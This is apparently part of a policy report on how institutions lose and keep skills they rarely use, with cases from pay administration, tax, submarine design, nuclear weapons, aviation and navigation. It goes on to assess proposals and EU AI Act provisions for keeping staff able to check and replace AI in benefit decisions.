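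The audit also reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing for a hearing in May, gives a pay accuracy of 98.4%. Both figures may be right. If 1.6% of payments are wrong and the errors fall at random, about a third of employees will receive at least one wrong payment over 26 paydays. A manager who sees only the 98.4% figure will think the system is nearly fixed and may not realize how many employees are still paid incorrectly.

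Advisers still processed 79,000 transactions by hand in the month to 25 March 2026, compared with 25,000 that went through automatically. The department wants AI to handle more cases and hopes automatic enrolment in benefits will free advisers for complex ones. This could shrink the backlog, but it could also take away the simple transactions on which some of the centre's recruits have learned.

### Denmark's tax agency

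Denmark merged its central and municipal tax administrations in 2005 into one agency, SKAT. The new agency was meant to offer the same level of service with fewer resources, mainly through new digital systems, according to the *Report on the financial management of the Ministry of Taxation* (2015) by Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office.

SKAT began six projects to modernise its systems, the first in 2004. Some ran about five years late, and by June 2014 the six had cost about 1.5 billion kroner, almost three times the amount originally planned. SKAT expected them to save the work of 905 full-time staff, about an eighth of the roughly 7,000 people it employed in 2015. Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT's (the Danish customs and tax administration) system modernization project* (2015) found that they had saved the work of 190. Meanwhile, SKAT's budget was shrinking. Between 2011 and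 2014 the agency spent less on core services and more on IT, other support and management.

The most expensive project was EFI, a system for collecting unpaid taxes and other debts to the state. When SKAT launched the first part in September 2013, it knew that EFI would inherit errors from the old data, such as wrong expiry dates for debts, and that some functions would be missing at first. But it had not worked out how many people it would need to do the missing tasks by hand, or for how long. According to Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014), SKAT moved 80% of its collection resources to fixing the problems in September 2014, which left the equivalent of about 240 full-time staff, out of 1,200, to collect money. Denmark abandoned EFI in 2015 and gave up the remaining savings.

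Unpaid debts were already growing in 2013, and nobody was certain of the total. Rigsrevisionen expected them to grow further while most of the collectors were busy with repairs.

An independent body within the ministry, responsible for due process, examined SKAT's work and found that staff did not know the relevant rules and guidance well enough. This does not establish that SKAT had lost its experts to automation. There was no earlier measurement to show whether the staff's knowledge had declined, and SKAT had been through repeated reorganisations since 2005, any of which could have separated people from the work they knew. Rigsrevisionen traced some of SKAT's mistakes to software that did not have due process built in, and others to management decisions or a lack of resources.

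The Danish auditors have better evidence for a simpler explanation, that SKAT managed its projects badly. It took large risks without basic management tools, could not produce budgets and accounts for each project, and had trouble with its suppliers. In Canada, the fall in files per adviser shows how much inexperience reduced productivity before the new software arrived. The Danish agency had weak systems and staff with gaps in their knowledge at the same time, but we don't know how far one caused the other.

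The Canadian and Danish governments both budgeted for savings from systems that did not yet work, and then had too few people to do the work when the systems failed. A benefits agency could make the same mistake even with very good AI if it cut its staff based on a demonstration.

### Failures that people notice

An employee who isn't paid usually finds out on payday, and her union hears soon afterwards. Even so, the Canadian department took four months to recognise that the Phoenix pay system had serious problems, and about another year to understand them better. Officials would get much less warning of errors by a capable AI system that decides benefit claims, because people who are wrongly refused may not complain.

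The Phoenix case is useful for judging what happens after a serious failure, when an office suddenly needs people who can do the work themselves. Canada needed them within weeks, but training them took a year or more. We can't use the case to judge whether good output would hide a loss of skill for years, because Phoenix's output was bad from the start.

Denmark's experience is closer to a hidden failure, because people who owe tax rarely complain when the agency doesn't collect it. SKAT met its official target for the tax gap in 2012 even though total tax arrears had grown, and Rigsrevisionen concluded that the targets did not cover enough of the agency's work. No AI was involved, but people reading the performance figures could still have missed the growing problem.

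Canada also lost its advisers within a few years, whereas an agency that stops training recruits loses its expertise over decades. The sudden loss did more damage at first but was probably easier to repair. In 2016 about 800 advisers in other departments still worked on federal pay every day, and many of those who had lost their posts could presumably have come back.

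## Programmes that keep rarely used skills alive

When Canada needed pay advisers again, some were still at work in other departments. Britain has no such reserve of nuclear submarine designers. Only one shipyard designs the submarines, and more than a decade can pass between new designs. American weapons laboratories, airlines and the US Navy also depend on skills that their people seldom use but might suddenly need. All of them have tried to keep or restore those skills, mostly after a loss or an accident showed what could go wrong.

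### Sixteen years between submarines

British submarine designers used to move straight from one class to the next. In *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005), RAND, an American research organisation, found that the first boats of successive classes had come eight to ten years apart. An attack submarine takes about ten years to design and build, so each project overlapped with the next. The interval grew to 16 years between the Vanguard class, which carries Britain's nuclear missiles, and the next class, the Astute.

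During the gap, employment at the yard in Barrow-in-Furness fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, according to RAND's later study, *Learning from Experience* (2011). Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers retired or changed careers. The yard kept some of the others busy with surface ships, which are much simpler. Replacing the designers was hard because potential recruits often thought submarine design had a limited future.

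The Ministry of Defence lost expertise too. It cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four and gave responsibility for the design to the main contractor, GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. Officials called the policy "eyes on, hands off". With four people on site and no system for tracking progress, the ministry could not tell how far behind the project was.

New three-dimensional design software raised costs, though both sides had expected it to save a great deal of labour. The software needed extensive changes before it could handle anything as densely packed as a submarine, and few British designers had used it. It eventually produced very detailed drawings, which confused the craftsmen at Barrow. They had worked from drawings with little detail and used their experience to decide how to build from them.

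By August 2002 the project was more than three years late. The ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of the company's designers and managers joined the work, roughly a dozen of them in Barrow and the rest over a secure data link. They helped produce the drawings and taught the yard newer building methods, and one of them eventually ran the project. By 2009 the first boat was 57 months late, and the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price.

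The gap in design work explains only part of this. The two sides signed the contract when very little of the design existed, at a price below the ministry's own estimate. The contract also paid the yard for the amount of pipe and cable it installed, so the yard started installing before the design was finished and later had to rip some of it out. RAND criticises the failure to estimate what the gap would cost and budget for it, but doesn't conclude that governments should always avoid gaps.

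### What a core of designers costs

In 2005 RAND recommended that Britain's Ministry of Defence pay for a permanent core of about 200 submarine designers, engineers and draughtsmen, at about £15 million a year. Designing a new class of missile submarine would require about 750 at its peak. The core would include a few people in some specialties and about two dozen in others, such as marine engineering. The people who lead a design matter most, because they take 10 to 15 years to develop.

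Such a core of 200 designers would have cost £240 million over the 16 years, about 18% of the Astute overrun. Leaving aside inflation and interest, it would have paid for itself by preventing that share of the overrun. It seems plausible that good designers could have prevented that much, but this is impossible to check, and they would not have corrected the contract.

The harder problem is finding enough suitable work for the core. RAND suggested improving the existing class, drawing up concepts for submarines that might never be built, and designing unmanned vehicles. It doubted that these would be enough even together, because they offered slightly too little work and some of it was the wrong kind. Designers got the best practice from working on a submarine that the navy intended to build. RAND therefore also studied when to retire the Vanguard boats, and found that replacing them after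 30 to 35 years would spread the design work most evenly.

The US Navy faced its own gap in submarine design work a few years later. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, calculated that keeping surplus designers would cost less than letting them go and rebuilding the workforce. But they preferred to start designing the next class five years early and spread the work over 20 years instead of 15, so that the designers would have a real boat to work on. However, parts of the design might be out of date by the time the boat is launched.

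The Navy began its next class, the Columbia, around the end of that decade, but in 2024 it estimated that the first boat would be 12 to 16 months late, partly because suppliers had delivered large components late. Keeping designers in practice does not maintain the skills of welders and turbine makers, who need steady work of their own.

Britain has since chosen the most expensive remedy, which is to build submarines continuously. In *A National Endeavour*, the UK government promises £6 billion over the current spending period to transform the industry and produce a submarine every 18 months. The money pays for much more than skills, including new facilities. According to The Maritime Executive's *UK pledges to double nuclear attack submarine force* (2025), the government plans up to 12 attack submarines to replace the seven Astute boats, the last of which was due to enter service in late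 2026. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Breaking Defense (2025) that this would need significant investment in people as well as buildings. It will be years before anyone can tell whether continuous production has prevented a repeat of the Astute programme's problems.

### The weapons laboratories

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its weapon designers can no longer test their judgement directly. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that much of what designers know is tacit. If design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and making them again would partly mean reinventing them.

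Part of their evidence is historical. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project. The delays can't be attributed to a lack of tacit knowledge alone, since the Soviet Union also had to build a new industry in a country devastated by war.

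MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen, and falling. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. Designers have an interest in saying so, and computers have improved enormously since. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that the loss of such knowledge would help disarmament, but the government wanted to preserve it.

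In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, needed a material it had last made in the 1980s, but it had largely lost the knowledge to make it. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit, which found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Los Alamos later explained that even the original staff had not known everything that made their process work, so fuller records would have helped but would still have been incomplete.

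GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the production problems cost $69 million to solve and delayed the first refurbished weapon by a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to press reports that treated this as proof of fading expertise, because the audit mainly described bad management. The agency had foreseen the risk and planned for it, but failed to carry out the plan effectively. It had also forgotten how to make the material, and poor management probably made relearning this slower and more expensive.

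The same audit describes a failure of oversight on another weapon. The Air Force officer responsible for checking the agency's work lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so, and did not raise the alarm when the agency left out tests it had agreed to run. Like the British ministry with its four people at Barrow, the Air Force had kept the authority to supervise but not enough of the knowledge needed to do it. It later appointed a nuclear engineer to the post, with a technical staff of more than 30.

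The Stockpile Responsiveness Program, which Congress created in 2015, is the clearest attempt in any of these institutions to keep a skill alive for its own sake. The law requires the agency to continually exercise every capability needed to design and produce a weapon, and to pass knowledge and direct experience from one generation of designers to the next. Teams work through design problems and sometimes build prototypes, without necessarily adding anything to the arsenal. Congress gave the program about $70 million for 2020, and it still had its own line in the 2024 budget.

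It is hard to tell how well the program works. The laboratories can count the exercises they complete and the young designers who take part, but they have no comparable group who trained without the program and no full test of the result. They also have several real weapons to modernise now, and that work may teach designers more than any exercise. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) reports that the agency began but did not finish analysing its needs for scientific and technical staff. An agency that doesn't know which skills it will be short of can easily spend its training money on the wrong ones.

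### Flying by hand

In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slow in clear weather and struck a seawall, killing three people. American investigators found that the pilots had misunderstood the plane's automation, and recommended that the airline have its pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had asked airlines that January to encourage manual flying when conditions allowed. European regulators gave similar advice in the spring. Following it cost an airline almost nothing, because pilots could practise on scheduled flights, but there was also no penalty for ignoring it. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand.

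The FAA also made some practice compulsory. Since 2019 American airline pilots have had to fly certain situations manually in a simulator, including slow flight and the loss of reliable airspeed readings. When the FAA issued the rule in 2013, it estimated that the whole rule, which also covers other kinds of training, would cost between $274 million and $354 million and bring benefits of $689 million. In 2022 it published longer guidance, *Flightpath Management*, which advises airlines to adopt policies on manual flying.

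American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. But simulator practice was compulsory for only the last six of those years, and aviation became safer in many other ways, so the record is weak evidence about the effect of practising manual flying. Halldale reported that pilots wary of their airline's monitoring still avoid flying by hand, so the advice to do so on ordinary flights seems to have had less effect than regulators hoped. An advantage of simulators is that pilots don't get into trouble there for being out of practice.

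Regulators also have to choose the right skills for pilots to practise. Casner and colleagues found that pilots retained their physical flying skills better than their thinking skills, so an hour of smooth manual landings might exercise the skills that need it least. Flying with a false airspeed reading is better practice, because the pilot has to work out which instrument to trust.

### Navigating by the stars

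The US Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s. In celestial navigation, a navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, then calculates the ship's position to within a mile or two. Satellite navigation was far more accurate and much less work. By 2015 the Navy was worried that an enemy could jam the satellite signals or attack ships' computers, and the academy began teaching the subject again. Ships' navigators had already resumed training in 2011, after a break of about five years.

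The Naval Academy's new lessons in celestial navigation took only about three hours. The Navy could restore the skill so easily because it had never really disappeared. The US Merchant Marine Academy had taught it without interruption, older naval officers had learned it as students, and the method is in textbooks. The Naval Academy's advanced navigation course still covered it in the early 2020s. Interference with satellite signals has since become common around the Baltic and the Black Sea.

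Three hours of instruction will teach an officer how celestial navigation works, but probably won't leave them able to take a good sight from a rolling deck two years later. Navigators can practise taking sights on any clear evening and immediately check their error against the satellite receiver.

No American warship is known to have been lost because its crew couldn't use a sextant during the years when the Navy didn't teach celestial navigation. The Navy may have been right both to drop the course in the 1990s and to restore it when the threat changed. It spends so little on the lessons that it doesn't need strong evidence that they work to justify keeping them.

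### What makes a skill recoverable

The US Naval Academy went without teaching celestial navigation for about as long as Britain went between new submarines. The academy restored the skill with a few hours of teaching, but the British shipyard needed several years and the help of 100 Americans to recover its design skills. One person can navigate by the stars using a book and check the answer. Designing a submarine takes hundreds of people who know how their parts fit together, and most mistakes appear years later. An institution deciding which skills to protect could start with those that a group holds collectively, that nobody has managed to write down, and whose errors are slow to appear.

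Who pays for practice also seems to matter a good deal. Pilots get simulator time because the law requires it, and Congress sets a budget line for the weapons designers. The British ministry saw its 50 people at Barrow as an overhead and cut them to save money. Practice that depends on the goodwill of a manager with other targets tends to disappear, as the FAA's advice on ordinary flights suggests.

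The people who have the skill must also still be around to teach it. RAND estimated that a design leader takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so a 16-year gap can remove a whole generation of them. Congress included the transfer of skills between generations in the law on the weapons program. Britain's plan to build a boat every 18 months should have a similar effect, because each new boat will start while the builders of the last one are still at work.

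A navigator can easily check whether the practice has worked, and a pilot can check fairly easily in a simulator. A submarine designer has to wait for sea trials. The weapons designers have no full test and must rely on calculation, partial experiments and each other's judgement. The payments for installed pipe showed that a poor measure can be worse than none.

These examples probably make such programmes look more successful than they usually are. They come from institutions that noticed a loss and had the money to respond. Offices that lost a skill without noticing, or lost one they turned out not to need, would not have started a programme.

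### Whether a ministry could do the same

A benefits agency has a great advantage over a shipyard because it doesn't have to invent practice. Thousands of real claims arrive every week, and its staff could decide some of them without AI. The skill is easy to identify, and experienced colleagues or a tribunal can check much of the work. The agency can also describe the failure it is preparing for, in which the system is down or a court has banned its use while people are waiting for money to pay their rent.

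The agency would have much less time, however. RAND expected a submarine design team to take about six years to grow from its core to its peak. Claimants can't wait that long, as a navy usually can, so the agency would have to keep a much larger number of ordinary caseworkers practised, not just a small core of experts.

A reserve of caseworkers would also need someone to fund it. Navies pay for skills they may never use because they cannot accept losing a submarine or a war, and airlines pay because crashes kill people and regulators require it. A finance ministry would be under less pressure to pay, because wrongly refused claims harm one household at a time and nobody promptly investigates the cause.

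Skill in giving policy advice is even harder to keep alive. A permanent secretary, the official who runs a British ministry, could not easily name the skill she wanted to protect, because much of it is spread across many people. She could ask a team to advise on an old problem without AI, but there would be no correct answer to mark the advice against, and the participants might remember what happened.

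Governments rehearse emergencies, the part of their work most like operating a submarine or flying a plane. In October 2016, more than 900 people from British government bodies and local services spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. The exercise was realistic enough to show that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic, and it produced 22 recommendations. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had completed eight of them.

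## Proposals for preserving the capacity to oversee AI

An agency can learn from an exercise exactly what its staff can't do and still leave most of the problems unfixed, as the British government did after its pandemic exercise. People who worry about AI and institutional competence therefore mostly propose permanent arrangements. They want agencies to measure how well staff perform without AI, reserve some work for people, or use AI in ways that leave trainees something to learn from. Some also propose sharing the cost of training between employers or relying on legal requirements. Nobody seems to have tested any of these proposals for several years in a public agency that uses modern AI, so the evidence mostly concerns single components.

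### Measuring what people can do without AI

In his Social Europe essay, Šucha proposes a "dependency index", for which an institution would regularly test what its people can do without AI and track the gap between their assisted and unaided performance. He says almost no institution records this figure. Five public-administration students, who had discussed some of their ideas with Bank of England staff, reach a similar view in LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*. They write that public bodies list the skills their staff should have, but few seem to check whether those skills are fading.

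The gap between caseworkers' scores with and without AI could, on its own, mislead an agency about whether they are losing skill. For example, they might decide 90% of test claims correctly with AI and 80% without it. If a better model raises the assisted score to 97%, the gap grows from 10 points to 17, although the caseworkers are as skilled as before. If both scores fall by ten points, the gap doesn't change. The agency would learn more from the unaided score and from an estimate of how many claims its staff could decide in a week without AI.

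Noticing that an AI system has decided a claim wrongly is also a different skill from deciding one unaided. To measure it, Lovett suggests planting plausible errors in AI output and counting how many of the errors people catch. Airports already do something like this, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. A benefits agency would need software that withdrew a planted decision before it reached a claimant.

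People find planted errors more easily if they expect them. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images of cluttered objects for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Caseworkers who know it is test week will probably catch more errors than they would in an ordinary week, so it would be better to plant a few errors throughout the year without warning. An agency that gave each of its 200 caseworkers one planted error a month would have 2,400 results a year. That is enough to estimate the agency's overall detection rate, but 12 results per person are too few to judge any one caseworker.

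Tests of unaided work would take little staff time. If each of the 200 caseworkers decided ten old claims twice a year, at an hour per claim, the testing would take 4,000 hours, or a little over two full-time posts, plus the time to mark the answers. The main danger is that the tests become a formality. A manager whose appraisal depends on the score could choose her best people, warn them in advance and let them practise on last year's claims. Some staff would also use AI secretly, as a third of the programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot. An outside body such as a national audit office could choose both the people and the claims at random, though it would need its own staff who understood benefits.

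An agency that tests its staff's skills could decide in advance how it will respond if scores fall. For example, it could require that staff get more work without AI before it extends AI to another task. Without such a rule, managers can explain away each bad result and do nothing to restore the lost skill.

Yao suggests that university examiners should assess whether students can account for work they did with AI. The same approach might suit policy advice, which has no list of correct answers. A senior official could ask a junior one to defend a briefing in person, explain which options it left out and say what would change the recommendation. Good managers have always done this, but they now have more reason to do it regularly.

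### A line around judgement

Šucha also wants institutions to set a boundary between tasks that AI may take over and judgement that it must never quietly replace. In science advice, he would let AI screen sources, sort material by urgency and make forecasts that people check against events every day, but not draft the options in a brief for a minister. He wants institutions to set the boundary in advance because it could otherwise disappear one case at a time without anyone deciding to remove it.

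This would protect the work of senior advisers better than the training of their successors. Screening sources is dull, but analysts learn to recognize weak studies by reading hundreds of them. An agency that wants to train novices therefore also needs to reserve some of its ordinary work for them.

The boundary is hard to draw, and it would make the work worse if AI becomes better than people at the reserved tasks. The students at the London School of Economics report that experienced professionals often disagree about which tasks they can safely hand over, and that the answer changes as the technology does. They recommend that organisations revisit the question regularly. Šucha could reply that if managers may redraw the boundary whenever money is short, they will only ever hand more tasks to AI. A reasonable compromise would be to allow changes but have a named official publish the reasons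 for each one. This would also make somebody responsible for whether the institution could manage without the system in five years, which Šucha says is currently in nobody's objectives.

An agency might also protect the wrong skills. If it draws its boundary in 2027, its recruits could still be adding up irregular earnings by hand in 2040, years after anyone needed to. Yao suggests choosing skills by asking what people need in order to answer for work they have delegated. They must be able to set its goals, give reasons for its results, contest those results, and refuse or revise the arrangement. They must also take part in the work enough to learn how to judge it. Adding up earnings contributes little to any of these, whereas explaining to a claimant why the agency thinks she still lives with her former partner contributes to several.

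Yao does not claim to have validated this list empirically, and the list leaves open how much practice each ability requires. A caseworker might need to calculate a few dozen incomes herself before she can spot a bad calculation. An agency could test this by training two groups of recruits, only one of which practices manual calculation, and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

### Delegation that leaves room to learn

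In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind describe how AI systems might divide a job between other AI systems and people. They propose that the software that assigns the work should also train novices, through "curriculum-aware task routing". In a benefits office, the software would track which kinds of claim each trainee could handle and send her slightly harder ones. At first an AI system might do part of the claim with her and supply a template, then gradually withdraw this help as she improved. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having trainees watch AI work. They also suggest that the software should occasionally give experienced people tasks that AI could do more efficiently, to keep them in practice.

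They report no test of these ideas. Routing would depend on knowing what the trainee can do, and the software would have to assess this from her unaided work, because judging her by claims she had decided with its help would lead it to move her on too soon. It would also build a detailed record of her weaknesses. If that record affected her promotion, she might avoid hard claims, as monitored pilots avoid flying by hand.

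A much simpler version needs no new software. Schmidtchen, writing for the Australian Public Service Academy, advises leaders to delay the use of AI in some work until a novice has struggled with the task unaided. He would use AI to remove administrative friction, such as searching a disorganised filing system, but keep the friction that teaches people, such as writing a poor first draft or defending a decision. Under this approach, a first-year caseworker could use an assistant to find the right form, but not to write the reasons for a refusal until she had tried to write them herself.

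Schmidtchen cites the experiments on persistence and the Polish colonoscopy study, but these don't show that delaying AI prevents a loss of skill. An experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) comes closer. They gave 199 people AI advice in several forms, some of which made people think before seeing or accepting it, for example by having them decide first. Those people relied less on wrong advice than people who received a recommendation with an explanation. However, participants rated the most effective designs worst. Lovett also cites a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors had to engage actively with an AI system's reasoning and diagnosed at least as well as before. Both studies tested people while they had AI available, so neither measured whether they kept their own skills for longer.

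Constant demands for reasons would soon annoy experienced staff, who might then approve everything. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to alarms because there are too many. They would let low-stakes work through smoothly and ask for a written justification when the AI system was uncertain or the situation was unusual. But current models are often overconfident when they are wrong, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, so a confident mistake about a separated couple would go through smoothly too. The agency could partly correct for this by also fully reviewing a random sample of confident decisions.

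### Five hundred claims a week

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a week and reserves 5% of them, or 500, for its 40 trainees to decide without AI. Each trainee gets 12.5 claims. At an hour and a half per claim, the reserved claims take 750 hours a week, the equivalent of 20 full-time posts, so each trainee spends half of her week on them.

In a year of 44 working weeks, the trainee decides 550 claims, about as many as the invented caseworker had handled before an odd tenancy first made her stop. But the trainee will rarely see anything unusual. If one claim in a thousand involves a particular fraud, the 500 claims reserved each week will include one such case every two weeks. With 40 trainees, each will see one about every 80 weeks. The agency would have to choose some of the reserved claims for their training value, or add old ones from the archive.

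Suppose too that the reserved work lasts two years and every trainee finishes and stays on as a caseworker. Then 20 trainees become caseworkers each year. If a tenth of the caseworkers leave each year, the agency can sustain about 200 of them. At one hour per claim, they could decide 7,500 claims a week with the AI switched off. That is three quarters of the normal load, so the agency could pay the most urgent claimants while it found another system. The 200 would also need to stay in practice. If each decided one claim a week without the AI, that would take another 200 hours a week, or a little over five posts.

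Whether this is fair to claimants depends on what happens to the trainees' mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 2% of decisions wrong and trainees get 15% wrong. No agency should then send out trainees' decisions unchecked, because 75 of the 500 claimants would get a wrong decision each week, compared with 10 if the AI had decided.

It could instead have the trainee commit to a decision before seeing the AI's. If the two differ, an experienced colleague decides without knowing which decision is the AI's. If we assume for simplicity that each claim is either granted or refused, that the trainee and the AI make mistakes independently, and that the colleague gets 5% of disputed claims wrong, the colleague would have to settle about 82 claims a week, and between five and six claimants would get a wrong decision. The claimants in the reserved group would then be better off than everyone else.

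This advantage disappears as AI improves. If the AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time, it makes two or three mistakes by itself in 500 claims, but the arrangement with the trainee and her colleague makes about four, because the colleague sometimes rejects the AI's correct answer. With these assumptions, claimants are worse off with this arrangement than with the AI alone once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.9%. Trainees and AI probably get some of the same claims wrong, so the advantage would disappear sooner.

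At that point the agency could send out the AI's answer and use the trainee's only for teaching. Claimants would lose nothing, but the trainee would know that nobody depended on her decision. She would also get less practice talking to claimants, because it would be hard to justify having her phone them about decisions the agency had already made. A better compromise might be to pay claimants at once if the AI grants the claim and have trainees help decide the possible refusals, where a second opinion is more useful.

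Choosing trainees' claims at random spreads any extra delay or risk fairly. If the agency picks instructive claims instead, self-employed people and separated couples will get trainees more often than pensioners with simple finances. Hospitals also let trainees practise on patients. But patients can often ask for someone else, while claimants can't go to another benefits agency. The agency should tell claimants when a trainee is working on their claim, let them opt out, and leave out people who are about to lose their homes.

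Deciding the disputed claims, at one hour each, takes about two posts. This brings the whole programme to about 28 posts, roughly a tenth of the 267 the agency would need to decide every claim by hand. That seems a reasonable number of staff to keep the agency able to work without the system. But if AI has cut the agency to 60 people, a finance ministry will see the programme as a staff increase of nearly half.

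### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, weakening one relevant duty and postponing others.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in its present form since July 2026 |
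| Article 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can understand, override and stop | From 2 December 2027 for benefit decisions |
| Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Give oversight to competent, trained people with authority | From 2 December 2027 for benefit decisions |

The original Article 4 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers wanted to spare smaller companies a burden, but the change also applies to ministries.

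Even the stricter version would have done little for a caseworker's knowledge of benefits. The Act's definition of AI literacy, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills to deploy AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A caseworker could meet that definition without knowing how housing benefit treats irregular earnings.

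The European Commission's *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that overseers can understand their limits, notice when they behave unexpectedly, interpret their output, and disregard that output or stop the system. The supplier must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. These requirements are useful, and an agency whose software had no override would be in serious trouble. But an override is only useful to someone who can tell that a decision is wrong.

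The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closest to protecting that ability. It requires an agency to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. A regulator could interpret competence to include being able to decide the claim oneself. But the article sets no test of competence and does not require the agency to train successors. An agency could comply in 2028 by appointing caseworkers who learned the work before AI arrived, but by 2045 it might have nobody suitable to appoint, even though its duty would be the same.

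The amendment delayed the high-risk rules for benefit decisions from August 2026 to December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems they already use into line, unless the design changes significantly before then. An agency that installs its system in the autumn of 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it, and might stop recruiting novices in that time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards among the reasons for the postponement. By then, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

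### Many small systems

Šucha's more basic objection to the AI Act is that it assesses systems one at a time. Suppose an agency buys one system to sort incoming letters, another to copy figures from payslips, a third to summarise files and a fourth to draft questions for employers. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts systems from the high-risk rules if they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment, provided that they don't profile people. Some of these four might profile claimants and lose the exemption, but others would probably keep it. Together the four do most of what a recruit would have done in her first year, although none of them decides anything.

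The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly address this. According to the law firm Freshfields, they apply the high-risk classification to AI agents that work together, and exempt only parts that are genuinely separable and strictly procedural or preparatory. This would stop a supplier from avoiding the classification by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. It would help less with unrelated systems that an agency buys over ten years. Even if every one of them counted as high-risk, the agency would have to arrange oversight for each system but would not have to work out which skills its recruits still practised.

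Šucha draws a comparison with environmental policy, where regulators learned to measure a pollutant's total as well as each source's emissions. An agency could do something similar with its recruits' work. Before buying another system, it would list a first-year caseworker's tasks and publish how many she still does herself. This would take a few days. Nobody knows how low the figure can safely go, so it would work better as a warning than as a legal limit.

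### Does required human review work?

Many laws and policies rely on a person to approve what a computer proposes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded from the research that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that a review requirement can make a poor system look safe enough to adopt. He proposed that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use the system.

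Experiments on whether people defer too much to automation have had differing results. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites older flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the cockpit automation was wrong, although they had the information to catch the problem. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring about officials, though they may defer too much to both. The civil servants also took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which had probably made them warier.

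The Allegheny staff resisted faulty scores better than the Los Angeles caseworkers resisted a chatbot's errors, so a required review can probably work if the reviewer knows the subject and has her own information and enough time. If ten people had to approve all of an agency's 10,000 weekly decisions, they would have two and a quarter minutes for each.

Wolfe's results also suggest that reviewers will miss a larger share of an AI's mistakes as it improves, because the mistakes become rarer and people are worse at spotting rare things. A reviewer who sees one wrong decision in 500 has little reason to expect the next decision to be wrong. She may end up in what Tomašev and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from the researcher Madeleine Elish, where a person has little control over the outcome but takes the blame for it.

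European data protection law already discourages token reviews. The World Economic Forum article points out that regulators expect the reviewer of an automated decision to have the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to weigh the relevant information. It proposes that rules also require a demonstrated ability to override the system. An agency could provide this demonstration by planting errors for reviewers to catch. This would take some of the agency's time and occasionally embarrass it, but a regulator would learn much more from the results than from a signature on every file. If reviewers caught hardly any of the errors, the agency might do better to stop reviewing every claim and have the same people examine a few hundred a week properly.

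### Paying for practice

Sharing the cost of training is the obvious remedy when each employer hopes to hire people whom others have trained. Lovett lists subsidies, tax credits and matching funds for employers who keep training novices, along with grants for professional associations that try new arrangements. He draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation for generations. They set clear boundaries, monitored each other and punished offenders mildly at first. Lovett suggests that professions experiment with similar approaches, but presents his proposals as hypotheses rather than recommendations.

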